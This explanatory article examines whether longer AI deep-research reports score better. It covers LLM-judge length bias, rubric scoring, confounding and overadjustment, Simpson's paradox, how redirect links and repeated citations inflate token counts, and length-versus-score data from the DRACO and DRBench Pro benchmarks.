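# Does a longer AI-generated report mean a better one? Length as a measure of quality

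## What a report's length can and cannot show

A deep research system is an AI system that runs many web searches, reads the pages and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI all offer one, and people use them for market analyses, literature reviews, policy questions and the like. The reports are long by any ordinary standard. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, put them at 5,000 to more than 50,000 tokens, which is 10 to 100 times what a language model usually writes in reply to a question. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, often a word or part of one.)

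AI systems differ considerably in how much they write, and length is easy to measure. A longer report has room for more findings, so its length can suggest thoroughness. However, *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 systems on 100 research tasks and found that longer reports were common but not consistently better. Explaining this result requires knowing how evaluators score quality and what a length count includes.

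### How evaluators score a report

A report on an open question has no answer key, so the obvious substitute is an overall grade, say from 0 to 10. Wang and colleagues abandoned this approach after trying it with LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare the outputs of other models. The grades agreed with human judgments less than 60% of the time, even though the instructions defined each grade. Once a judge had made a favourable assessment, it rarely went back to check for errors.

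Benchmarks still rely on LLM judges because human experts are slow and expensive. The judge is given the original question, the report and the form of verdict wanted, and may also receive criteria or a reference text. It returns a verdict, with or without reasons. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure and gives an example of how it can go wrong. A user had asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long but spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem, which was the point of the question. The judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

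Evaluators can instead compare two reports side by side and choose the better one. A system's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. Presentation order affects the choice more than it should. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini contradicted its earlier preference in 78.7% of pairs. Wang and colleagues, who use paired comparison to score depth of analysis, therefore show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results. A win rate also depends on the opponent, and it alone does not show why one report won.

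The most detailed method is the rubric, a list of separate, often weighted criteria that the judge checks one by one. Sharma and colleagues had human experts write 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks. Each criterion carries a weight between −5 and 5, and the negative ones describe faults. The judge gives a verdict of 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. The score is the sum of each weight times its verdict, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric has weights of 5, 3 and −2. A report that fully meets the 5-point criterion, partly meets the 3-point one and commits the fault scores (5 + 1.5 − 2) / 8, or about 0.56.

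If the system adds 3,000 words that bear on none of the criteria, the score stays at 0.56. If the added words happen to complete the half-met criterion, it rises to 0.75. Extra text can lower the score only if a negative criterion covers it, and it always has some chance of raising the score. Sharma and colleagues included negative criteria for irrelevance and verbosity, but under a rubric without them, a writer has no reason to stop adding text.

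### What the count counts

Characters and words are straightforward units, though a counter that splits text at spaces will treat a 300-character web address as one word. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens for a model, and tokenizers differ. The tokenizer in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same text into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as the one in Opus 4.6, depending on the kind of content. The token counts of two identical reports could therefore differ by about a third. Running every report through one fixed tokenizer, as Chen and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

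Billed output tokens, the output count that a provider reports for a request, include the reasoning that current models do before they answer as well as the visible text. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a page of developer documentation, contains a sample record of 348 output tokens, of which 312 were used for thinking and about 36 for the answer. OpenAI also bills hidden reasoning as output, and says it can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response. A request can even use up its whole token allowance on reasoning and end before the model has produced any visible text. Comparing systems by billed output therefore mostly measures effort or cost rather than report length.

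Even the visible text includes links, citation markers and reference lists, which nobody reads as text. In some systems they add a great many tokens. For most purposes the better measure is prose length, which is the number of words left after removing these and any markup.

### Why length and score may move together

Suppose an evaluator has chosen a unit and finds that length and score are correlated, positively or negatively. At least four mechanisms could produce this correlation, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

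Harder tasks need more text. A comparison of pension systems in twelve countries takes more words than an account of one, and offers more places to go wrong. The task then affects both length and score, which makes it a confounder, a factor that makes two measured things move together by influencing both. As *Common mistakes in biostatistics* explains for medical research, a confounder lies outside the causal pathway between the two things under study. Here, the task would make length look harmful even if every added word were useful. If the broad tasks also had the richest sources, it would make length look helpful instead. The task's effect on the score is not small. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for scoring with rubrics, includes a test of three deep research systems on 65 questions about AI research, in which two LLM judges agreed more consistently on which questions were hard than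 on which system was best.

Formatting also adds tokens, and it confounds comparisons between systems in much the same way. A developer chooses both a system's citation style and its underlying model. Because the style affects token count and the model affects quality, token count and quality end up correlated though neither affects the other. Evaluators can largely avoid this problem by measuring only the length of the prose.

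Length plays a different role when more research yields more content. A system that reads more pages finds more to report, which earns a higher score and takes more words to state. Research improves the report through this added content, so the content is a mediator, meaning something through which a cause has its effect. Strictly speaking, word count only rises along with the content, but the two are hard to separate in practice.

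Judges may also like long text for its own sake. Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour or penalise a text for its length when the content is equally good, and there is evidence of it in both people and models. If judges have this bias, length is again a mediator between the system and its score, but its effect on the score now reflects nothing of value to the reader. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which studied short chatbot answers, therefore calls length an "undesirable mediator". A bias towards long text makes it worthwhile to pad a report, that is, to add length without adding relevant information.

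Not all padding helps an answer win. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) pasted together three copies of the same GPT-4 answer and had a GPT-4 judge compare the result with the original. The tripled answers won fewer than half of the comparisons, whereas answers GPT-4 wrote when asked for detail beat its ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the verdict mainly through the amount of information in the answer, which they call information mass. But they measure information mass statistically, as conditional entropy, and worry that merely extending an answer can inflate it. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can spot crude repetition, but not that it can tell new information from fluent filler.

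### What goes missing when one corrects for length

Estimating how the reports would have scored at equal length, and comparing those estimates, removes the effect of length bias but can also remove some of the effect of good research. This is because more research can make a report longer as well as better, and a correction that sets length equal doesn't separate that effect from the bias.

Suppose one system beats another by 10 points. Six of the points come from additional findings that take 2,000 more words to state, three come from the judge's preference for long text, and one comes from better reasoning that takes no extra words. Suppose also that findings and words rise strictly together. The total effect of choosing the better system is 10 points, but only one point remains when length is held fixed. The glossary in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*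 would call that point the controlled direct effect, which is the effect that remains after eliminating any variation in the mediator (here, length). Holding length fixed rightly removes the three points of bias, but it also removes the six points that come from findings any user would be glad to have.

Epidemiologists call this error overadjustment. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not always towards the null* that adjusting for something the mediator causes also produces the error, because it partly adjusts for the mediator itself. Word count is such a variable, since a report's content affects its length. They also show that overadjustment can enlarge an effect, contrary to the common belief that it only shrinks one. In their simulated data on education and breast cancer, better-educated women had a risk 2 percentage points higher than others. Adjusting for smoking,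 which education reduces, raised the difference to 13 points.

Wang and colleagues note that longer reports are more likely to contradict themselves. If a system's extra length mainly adds errors, holding length fixed hides those errors and makes the system look better than it is. An evaluator therefore needs to know something about what the extra text contains before deciding whether to correct for length, and the correlation between length and score doesn't show that. Sharma and colleagues face this problem even though they score reports on separate criteria. Longer reports may satisfy more criteria because they contain more information, or because the judges favor length even on supposedly objective checkpoints. They write that telling these explanations apart would take experiments that vary the length while holding the information constant.

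### Which reports one compares

A correlation between length and quality can describe at least three comparisons, and a result for one of them need not hold for another.

Comparing systems by average length and average score doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the systems also differ in other ways, including their underlying model, number of searches, citation style, and instructions on how much to write. A comparison of 17 systems has 17 data points.

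Comparing one system's reports on different tasks keeps the model and house style roughly constant, but differences in the tasks' difficulty and breadth confound the comparison.

Comparing reports on the same task removes that problem, but if different systems wrote them, differences between the systems can again affect the comparison. If the same system wrote them in repeated runs, one run may happen to find more than another, which can affect both length and score. A comparison isolates the effect of length only if somebody takes one report and changes its length without changing its information.

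These comparisons can point in opposite directions, as a small invented example shows. Two systems each write a report on the same two tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 2,000 words, score 70 | 3,000 words, score 74 |
| System B | 8,000 words, score 50 | 9,000 words, score 54 |

Within each system, the longer report scores 4 points higher. But on each task the shorter report scores 20 points higher, because system A wrote it. A straight line fitted to all four reports, ignoring which system wrote them, shows the score falling by about 3.1 points for every additional 1,000 words, with a correlation of about −0.93. An evaluator who had only this pooled result would report that longer reports tend to be worse, while one who looked only at system B would report that they tend to be better.

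Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give a close parallel from the study of reaction times. People who respond faster also tend to be more accurate, but any one person who speeds up becomes less accurate. Both can be true because a difference between people need not match the change within each person. They note that a complete reversal appears in only 1.67% of simulated tables of random data. Research reports call for more caution, because Wang and colleagues found that length varies more between systems than between tasks. Where that holds, a pooled correlation mostly reflects differences between systems, as in the table above.

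The practical remedy is to measure the association within each system and then combine the results. *Repeated Measures Correlation* describes a statistic for doing this, illustrates it with data from 11 people who each completed four blocks of a visual search test, and warns that it is improper to treat all the observations as independent. The statistic would be positive for the invented data, but that would not show that system A could raise its score from 70 to 74 by writing another 1,000 words on task 1. Task 2 may have both called for a longer report and been easier to do well.

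## How redirect URLs and repeated citations inflate a token count

Two reports with identical sentences can differ by thousands of tokens if one prints a long web address after every claim and the other prints a short citation number. Some systems cite sources through redirect URLs, long addresses that forward the reader to the source's own address. Some also print the link or full reference for the same source more than once. Both practices can inflate the token count.

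### Where redirect URLs come from

Google's Gemini models can search the web before they answer, which Google calls grounding. According to Google Cloud's developer documentation page *Grounding with Google Search*, a grounded response contains the text of the answer and metadata that lists the sources and records which part of the text each one supports. The application that displays the answer has to combine the two, so its developer decides whether the reader sees each source as a small number, a clickable phrase or a full web address.

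The documentation contains a three-sentence sample answer about the weather in Chicago, with two sources. One source supports the second sentence and both support the third, which makes three citations. Google Cloud also tells developers to show web sources "both inline and in aggregate", meaning beside the claims and again in a list. An application that printed the full address in both places would print five addresses, three in the text and two in the list.

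These addresses may be redirects. In *Feature Request*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, a developer complains that the metadata gives only a redirect URL for each web source. The title field holds just the name of the website, and no field holds the page's address. Google's documentation uses the term "redirect URLs" only for image sources.

It is less clear how common redirects are today. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet service to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day from June to September 2026. Gemini linked some of its sources through a redirect service, but these links made up only 1.8% of all citations. Gemini supplied about two thirds of the citations, so redirects were less than 3% of its own. However, the researchers collected brief answers through the companies' developer interfaces. Google's Deep Research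 product may handle links differently, so an evaluator has to check the reports in question.

A redirect URL takes up many tokens because it contains a long identifier with no words in it, except by accident. A typical tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of the character sequences that occur most often in a large body of text. A common word such as "research" is usually one token, but few of the identifier's longer sequences are in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer has to cut it into pieces of one, two or three characters. English prose averages roughly four characters per token. If a random string averages two, a 200-character address takes 100 tokens, about as many as 77 words of prose. The address of an ordinary web page is usually shorter and contains real words, so it takes far fewer.

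### A worked example

Suppose a report has 6,000 words of prose, or 7,800 tokens at 1.3 tokens per word, and cites 40 sources a total of 110 times. Suppose also that a redirect link takes 100 tokens, an ordinary web address takes 25, and a numbered marker takes 3 (two brackets and a number). The table shows the length of the same report under five citation styles.

| Citation style | Link tokens | Marker tokens | Total tokens | Tokens per word of prose |
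|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect link at every citation | 11,000 | 0 | 18,800 | 3.13 |
| Redirect link once per source | 4,000 | 0 | 11,800 | 1.97 |
| Numbered markers, with 40 redirect links in a list | 4,000 | 330 | 12,130 | 2.02 |
| Numbered markers, with 40 ordinary addresses in a list | 1,000 | 330 | 9,130 | 1.52 |
| Numbered markers, with the sources kept outside the report | 0 | 330 | 8,130 | 1.36 |

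The longest version has 2.3 times as many tokens as the shortest, although readers see the same 6,000 words in both. Links make up 59% of the longest version's tokens. Linking each source only once removes 70 duplicate links, which take up 7,000 tokens. Replacing the redirects in the reference list with ordinary addresses removes another 3,000.

This inflation can make the shorter of two reports look longer. If a second system wrote 9,000 words with the same 110 numbered markers but kept its sources outside the report, its total would be 12,030 tokens. The 6,000-word report with redirect links would have 56% more tokens, even though its prose is a third shorter.

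The figure of 100 tokens per link is an assumption. At 50 tokens per link, the first version would have 13,300 tokens, and at 150 it would have 24,300. Links use more tokens than the prose once they average more than about 71 tokens each. The number of citations matters just as much as link length, because total link tokens equal the number of printed links times their average length.

### What published length figures include

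One could check this arithmetic by removing the links from real reports and measuring how much shorter they become. Several benchmarks publish average report lengths, but none isolates the effect of redirect URLs or duplicated citations, and many don't make clear whether the count includes links.

*MiroEval* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports average lengths for 13 deep research systems. On tasks without attachments, they range from 7,585 for Grok to 61,739 for Kimi. The table gives no unit, and the accompanying text doesn't mention links or reference lists. The unit is probably characters, because *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured characters and its average of 51,800 for an earlier version of Gemini's system is close to the 49,343 for Gemini in *MiroEval*. *DeepResearchEval* also doesn't specify whether its count includes links. Redirect URLs inflate a character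 count somewhat less than a token count, because a 200-character address takes twice as many tokens as 200 characters of prose. But 110 such addresses would still add 22,000 characters, which is more than the average length of a whole report from several systems in either benchmark.

Averages for the same product also vary widely between benchmarks. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives an average of 1,245 tokens for Perplexity's reports, while Sharma and colleagues give 3,664. The two benchmarks used different questions and perhaps different versions or settings of the product, but handling links differently could also contribute to the gap. The published averages alone don't show which of these differences explain it.

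Reporting text and citations separately is more informative. *DRBench Pro* (2026) does this for part of its evaluation, with separate columns for words in the final report and citation markers that point to a valid source. A reader can then see whether a system writes more, cites more or does both.

### Tokens per word as a diagnostic

When a benchmark reports both words and tokens, the ratio of tokens to words is a clue to what the files contain. Links raise the ratio because each address counts as at most one word but many tokens. In the worked example, it rises from 1.3 for the prose alone to 3.13 with a redirect link at every citation.

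Sharma and colleagues publish both word and token counts for three systems. They converted the systems' PDF reports to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple markup, before counting. The last column of the table below shows how many tokens would be left over if all the words were ordinary prose at 1.3 tokens each.

| System | Mean words | Mean tokens | Tokens per word | Tokens left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
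| ChatGPT | 6,270 | 10,170 | 1.62 | 2,019 (20%) |
| Gemini | 7,519 | 12,153 | 1.62 | 2,378 (20%) |
| Perplexity | 1,829 | 3,664 | 2.00 | 1,287 (35%) |

Perplexity's ratio is much higher, which suggests that links or markup take up a larger share of its reports. Sharma and colleagues report 31 citations for Perplexity. If that figure applies to these reports, the leftover tokens come to about 42 per citation, which is plausible for an ordinary web address and the punctuation around it.

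A high ratio of tokens to words can also have causes other than links. Tables contain many separator characters, and numbers, chemical names, program code and foreign words all take more tokens per word than everyday English. The ratio for plain prose also varies with the tokenizer. A system that answers in tables of prices and dates could reach 2.00 without including any URLs. The only way to find the cause is to look at the files, and the ratio is mainly useful for choosing which to check first. For example, Perplexity's shortest report by word count had 128 words, and none of its reports had fewer than 539 tokens. The 128-word report therefore had at least 4.2 tokens per word, so most of it must have been something other than ordinary English prose.

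A low ratio can be more conclusive. Sharma and colleagues put Gemini's citations at 111. If an average Gemini report had contained that many redirect links of 100 tokens each, the links would have used 11,100 of its 12,153 tokens and left about 1,050 for more than 7,500 words, which is impossible. The converted files must therefore have contained far fewer links or far shorter ones. One likely reason is the file format, since a PDF can store an address behind a clickable number, and a converter may keep the number and drop the address. Copying the same report from a web page as Markdown could preserve every address. Because the ratio depends on the file as much as on the system that wrote the report, evaluators who collect reports from different systems in different formats may create a length difference themselves.

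### The longest reports in LongJudgeBench

The widest range of lengths, from about 2,000 to about 158,000 tokens, is in a set of 200 Chinese reports reused in LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues' benchmark of LLM judges. The reports come from an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, for which systems from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity each answered the same 50 questions. The mean length is 18,013 tokens, nearly twice the median of 9,605, because some of the reports are very long.

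Chen and colleagues do not describe what the longest reports contain. In plain Chinese text, 158,000 tokens would fill a book. A report of median length would need nearly 1,500 redirect links of 100 tokens each to reach the same total. Neither seems likely in an answer to a single question, and the longest reports could contain a mixture of text, links and repeated or copied material.

The same benchmark has a second set of 640 reports, in Chinese and English, which Chen and colleagues collected and kept as Microsoft Word (DOCX) files. The older set is plain text. The newer set's median length is almost the same, at 9,610 tokens, but its mean is only 10,131. So the typical report is about equally long in both sets, and the extreme lengths that raise the average are largely confined to the plain-text set. Links could explain this, because a Word file can store a link's address apart from the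 visible text and plain text can't. However, the two sets also differ in their questions, languages and systems, so the comparison doesn't show that links are the cause. Confirming that would require counting the tokens that links take up in the longest files.

The ratio of tokens to words doesn't help with Chinese reports, because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. The share of Latin letters and digits is a better clue. If most of the characters are Latin, the report probably consists largely of web addresses or foreign references.

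Chen and colleagues found that some judges could not score some of the longest inputs because the report, reference text and rubric together were longer than the model could take in. If links caused the excess, a change in formatting would have avoided the failure.

### How often reports cite the same source

Redirect URLs add tokens to every printed link, so the total also depends on how many times a report prints a link for the same source. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) counted these repeats in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, a study of the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant, which writes short literature reviews. They asked Asta ten questions about research evaluation, such as how well the h-index measures a researcher's impact, and asked all ten again four days later.

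In the first round, the ten reports cited 262 listed references 743 times in the text, or about 2.8 times each. The second-round reports cited 273 references 737 times, or 2.7 times each. The rate varied by question. A report on the state of webometrics, the quantitative study of the web, cited eight references 38 times, nearly five times each, while one on gender disparities in science cited 38 references 70 times, less than twice each.

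Like Asta, Gemini Deep Research cites the same sources repeatedly. *ReportBench* (2025) reports that it averaged 96.2 cited statements and 32.4 references per report, or about three statements per reference. The underlying model, used on its own, cited fewer sources and cited each one less often on average, with 6.6 cited statements and 4.3 references per report, or about 1.5 statements per reference.

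Asta's citations are short, and a reader clicks on one to see the paper's title and authors. The first-round reports averaged 2,363 words in their main sections, or about 3,070 tokens at 1.3 tokens per word. They also averaged 74 citations, so printing a 100-token link at each one would have added 7,400 tokens, and links would have made up 71% of the total. Linking each reference only once would have added about 2,600 tokens.

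The two reports on the repeated question about altmetrics, which measure online attention to research, show how links could make a token count misleading. The second report had 2,137 words, 11% fewer than the first, but it had 74 citations and the first had 52. With a full link at each citation, the second would have had about 10,200 tokens and the first about 8,300, so the report with fewer words would have appeared 22% longer.

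A report that takes a definition from a paper in its introduction and a statistic from the same paper ten pages later should cite the paper in both places, because a reader who doubts the statistic needs to know where it came from. Reprinting the paper's full URL or reference each time adds nothing, since a short marker that points to one entry in a list gives the reader the same information in about three tokens.

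Repeated citations matter when judging how broadly a report is researched. The webometrics report looks well sourced because it has thirty-eight citation markers, but they lead to only eight papers, and Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa note that a few works may carry a lot of weight in such reports. An evaluator needs to count both markers and papers, because the number of papers alone wouldn't show that the report cited a source for most of its claims.

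Redirect URLs make distinct sources harder to count. Two different redirect URLs can lead to the same page, and a program that compares the URLs will count two sources. *Feature Request*, written by a developer, gives this as one reason to provide the original addresses.

### A procedure for counting

An evaluator can deal with all of these problems by separating a report into its parts before counting tokens. The evaluator has to identify the sources before removing the links, because the links contain the information needed to identify them.

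1. Keep an untouched copy of each report, then follow every redirect URL and record the address of the page it leads to. Do this soon after collecting the reports, because redirects expire. When Chen and Koudas met an expired one, they could still credit the citation to a website, because Gemini gives the site's name in the link's title, but they could no longer tell which page it was.

2. Merge addresses that lead to the same page. Chen and Koudas put the website's name in lower case and remove "www", tracking parameters, trailing slashes and any ending that points to a spot within the page. This catches trivial variants. It doesn't catch a paper that a report cites once from a journal and once from a preprint server, so a person should look through the merged list. The number of entries left, together with any sources that the report cites without a link, is the number of distinct sources.

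3. Count the citation markers in the text. Systems use several formats, and a program written for one will miss the others. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark of search systems, gives its judge a list of formats to look for, including plain numbers in brackets, numbers that carry a full link, and the word "citation" followed by a number. Two markers after one sentence count as two.

4. Strip out links, markers, reference lists and markup, but keep the visible words of any linked phrase. Reports converted from PDF need extra care here. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) examined 2,420 addresses in scholarly documents and found that about 18% were split across lines. A program that removes only the first line of such an address leaves the rest behind as a meaningless string, which then counts as prose. Programs also make the opposite mistake. According to *How Far Are We from Genuinely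 Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), the rules that DeepResearch Bench uses to extract links can take an ordinary academic reference for a web address.

5. Remove repeated passages, keeping the first occurrence. A program can find identical sentences quickly, but paraphrases require comparing paragraphs in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of paragraphs. A report with 60 paragraphs has 1,770 pairs. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, which checks for redundancy in this way, therefore stops at 30. A summary at the start or end of a report repeats its findings on purpose, so the evaluator should decide in advance whether to keep it and apply the same rule to every system.

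6. Count what remains, and state the rule. Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, set a good example in a study of 109,393 journal articles. They define a word as a run of at least two characters between spaces, say that their count includes the reference list, and explain that they chose this rule because it came closest to manual counts. Including the list makes their count higher than prose length, but a reader who knows the rule can allow for the difference.

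The result is three numbers for each report: prose length, distinct sources and citation markers. The report in the worked example would have 6,000 words, 40 sources and 110 markers under any of the five citation styles, as long as the evaluator could recover the source list. Its raw token count ranged from 8,130 to 18,800 across the same styles. If the evaluator found 500 words of repeated text in step 5, prose length would fall to 5,500 and the other two numbers would stay the same.

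Links make a report easier to trust, even if a length count excludes them, because readers can use them to check claims in seconds. Counting the links doesn't show whether the linked pages support those claims. Redirect URLs are less useful for checking because they don't show which page they lead to and they stop working when they expire. An ordinary address uses fewer tokens and gives the reader more information.

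Developers can also have the model cite sources with short codes instead of web addresses. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) describes a system that instructs the model not to write web addresses in the body of a report. Each piece of evidence comes with a short code that stands for one specific address, and the model copies the code into any sentence that uses the evidence. Readers can still trace each claim to its source, and the length of the addresses has very little effect on the length of the text.

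## DRACO and DRBench Pro: average length against average score

Two benchmarks from 2026, DRACO and DRBench Pro, publish an average length and an average score for each system. Systems that write more have a moderate tendency to score higher in DRBench Pro, but not in DRACO. Much of this difference between the benchmarks comes from what each one counts and rewards.

### How DRACO scores a report

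*DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns real requests to Perplexity's deep research product into 100 research tasks. Nine of its ten authors work at Perplexity and the tenth at Harvard. They started with 1,000 requests from September and October 2025 where the user had reacted badly to an answer, and took this as a sign that the request was difficult. A language model then removed personal details and made the requests more specific, for example by adding a time span or competitors to compare. One task is to find out who designed the treehouses at a 2008 garden exhibition, and another is to compare three expensive cameras for a fashion photographer.

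Each task has a rubric with an average of 39.3 criteria. About half concern factual accuracy, and the others cover depth of analysis, presentation and citations. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Pro, marks each criterion as met or not met. Scores are calculated with the formula Sharma and colleagues use, and negative results count as zero.

Of the 3,934 criteria, 415 are negative. Each task has on average about 35 criteria that can add points and about four that can subtract them. No positive criterion is worth more than 20 points. Most penalties outside medicine range from −10 to −25, but a dangerous medical recommendation can lose a report 500 points.

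### A rank correlation of zero

Zhong and colleagues tested seven configurations. Perplexity's product ran on two Claude models, and OpenAI's ran on o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The rows labelled Claude Opus show the ordinary models with web search and a tool for running code.

| Configuration | Score (%) | Mean output tokens | Score rank | Token rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
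| Perplexity (Opus 4.6) | 70.5 | 8,807 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Perplexity (Opus 4.5) | 67.2 | 14,314 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8 | 8,143 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 22,066 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI (o3) | 52.1 | 24,944 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 6,174 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 41.9 | 12,615 | 7 | 4 | 9 |

The last three columns show the values needed to calculate Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings. It equals 1 if the orderings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared rank differences and n is the number of items. Here S is 56 and n is 7, so the correlation is 1 − 336/336 = 0. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the values themselves, is about −0.04.

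The correlation is exactly zero partly by luck. Zhong and colleagues also scored the reports with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges. Both ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above o3, and that swap alone changes the rank correlation to −0.21. Leaving out any one configuration gives a value between −0.43 and 0.20. With only seven configurations, a correlation must reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the table is compatible with a moderate positive or negative relationship between length and score.

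The relationship also depends on the criterion. The correlation is again zero for factual accuracy, but 0.32 for breadth and depth of analysis. Perplexity used 63% more output tokens with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 version scored 7.1 points higher on breadth and depth, but 5.0 points lower on factual accuracy, 5.4 points lower on presentation, and lower overall. Within both the OpenAI pair and the plain Claude pair, the model with more output tokens scored higher overall.

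Input tokens track the score much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Perplexity with Opus 4.6 took in an average of 778,711 tokens per task, compared with 44,587 for o3. The comparison can't separate the benefit of reading more from differences in design. The four configurations with the most input all ran on Claude models, and the input count can include the same page many times when an agent calls its model repeatedly.

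### What the output tokens may include

Zhong and colleagues attribute the high token counts of o3 and Gemini to "a more verbose response style". They don't define output tokens, though, and the counts may include text that no reader saw. They ran o3 through OpenAI's developer interface, where hidden reasoning counts as output.

Other measurements suggest that o3's reports were much shorter than 24,944 tokens. Sharma and colleagues found about 10,170 visible tokens in ChatGPT's reports on other tasks. In *DRBench Pro*, reports from o3's deep research version averaged 5,298 words, or about 6,900 tokens at 1.3 tokens per word. If o3's reports for DRACO were similar in length, between 59% and 72% of its output tokens were not part of the visible report.

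Links probably don't explain the whole gap. If an ordinary web address takes 25 tokens, a report would need about 700 links to add 18,000 tokens. Hidden reasoning is a more plausible explanation, but we can't be sure without a breakdown of the counts. The Claude counts may also include programs that the models wrote to analyse data.

So a high count doesn't necessarily mean that a system is verbose. DRACO found zero correlation between score and total output, but the correlation between score and visible report length could be different.

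The comparison between o3 and Perplexity also differs between the two benchmarks. In DRACO, o3 used 2.8 times as many output tokens as Perplexity with Opus 4.6. In DRBench Pro, Perplexity's reports were 70% longer than o3's in words. The tasks and the version of Perplexity's product differed, so neither result shows which company's system is wordier in general.

### Other differences between DRACO's configurations

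Perplexity built the benchmark, and its product took the top two places. Some of the design works against Perplexity. The tasks came from users who were unhappy with its answers, and experts revised any rubric on which it scored above 90%, sending back about 45% of the tasks at this stage. But the tasks reflect what Perplexity's customers ask for, and Perplexity decided how to run its competitors' products in the test.

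The prompt for the two plain Claude models asked for an explanation, an "exact answer" and a confidence percentage. This format suits a short factual question better than a request for a market analysis, and it may have kept the answers short. These two configurations had the lowest token counts. Among the five deep research configurations alone, the rank correlation is −0.4, but five items are too few to support a conclusion.

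DRACO scores have risen since the original test. Anthropic still uses the benchmark and gives it a section in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. By mid-2026 the highest score on Steel.dev's leaderboard was 86.4%, from Anthropic's own evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. That evaluation used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points, so the result isn't directly comparable with Perplexity's 70.5%.

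### Length and coverage in DRBench Pro

DRBench Pro gives the average number of words in the final report, which is a better measure of length than a token count because links inflate it much less. The benchmark covers 16 configurations and 144 research questions.

It scores only how much relevant knowledge a report contains. For each question, the developers built a tree of facts from Wikipedia. The topic is at the root, ten research directions branch off, and each direction leads to more specific facts up to three steps away. In the tree for roguelike video games, the first fact is that the 1980 game *Rogue* gave the genre its name. The second is that a character who dies in *Rogue* stays dead, and the third is that some players get around this by restoring saved files.

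An LLM judge checks whether the report covers each of about 306 such facts. Breadth gives the ten directions equal weight. Within a direction, the first-step fact supplies 60% of the breadth score, the second-step facts 24% and the third-step facts 16%. Depth puts more weight on detail and on the directions the report covers best. If a report covers every link in a chain, the three shares become 25%, 19% and 56%. Overall coverage for a question is the square root of the product of breadth and depth.

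In the table, "product" means a complete deep research system, "search" means a model with its provider's web search, and "local" means a model in the benchmark's own research program. This program gives every model the same copy of Wikipedia, the same tools and the same budget.

| Configuration | Type | Mean words | Coverage (%) | Breadth (%) | Depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Product | 8,987 | 46.1 | 40.0 | 54.1 |
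| o3 Deep Research | Product | 5,298 | 49.5 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Search | 5,273 | 57.0 | 53.1 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Search | 4,447 | 47.8 | 43.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen Deep Research | Product | 4,076 | 35.2 | 29.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Search | 3,091 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 44.1 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | Search | 3,049 | 44.8 | 40.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Local | 2,302 | 47.9 | 46.6 | 50.4 |
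| MiniMax M3 | Local | 1,995 | 45.3 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
| Grok 4.5 | Search | 1,732 | 51.0 | 49.1 | 53.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | Local | 1,599 | 45.3 | 44.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Search | 1,523 | 45.5 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Local | 1,477 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Local | 1,380 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Local | 859 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 37.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Local | 630 | 32.0 | 30.4 | 34.8 |

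Length has a rank correlation of 0.54 with overall coverage, 0.29 with breadth and 0.77 with depth. But Grok 4.5 came second in coverage with 1,732 words, while Qwen Deep Research came second from last with 4,076.

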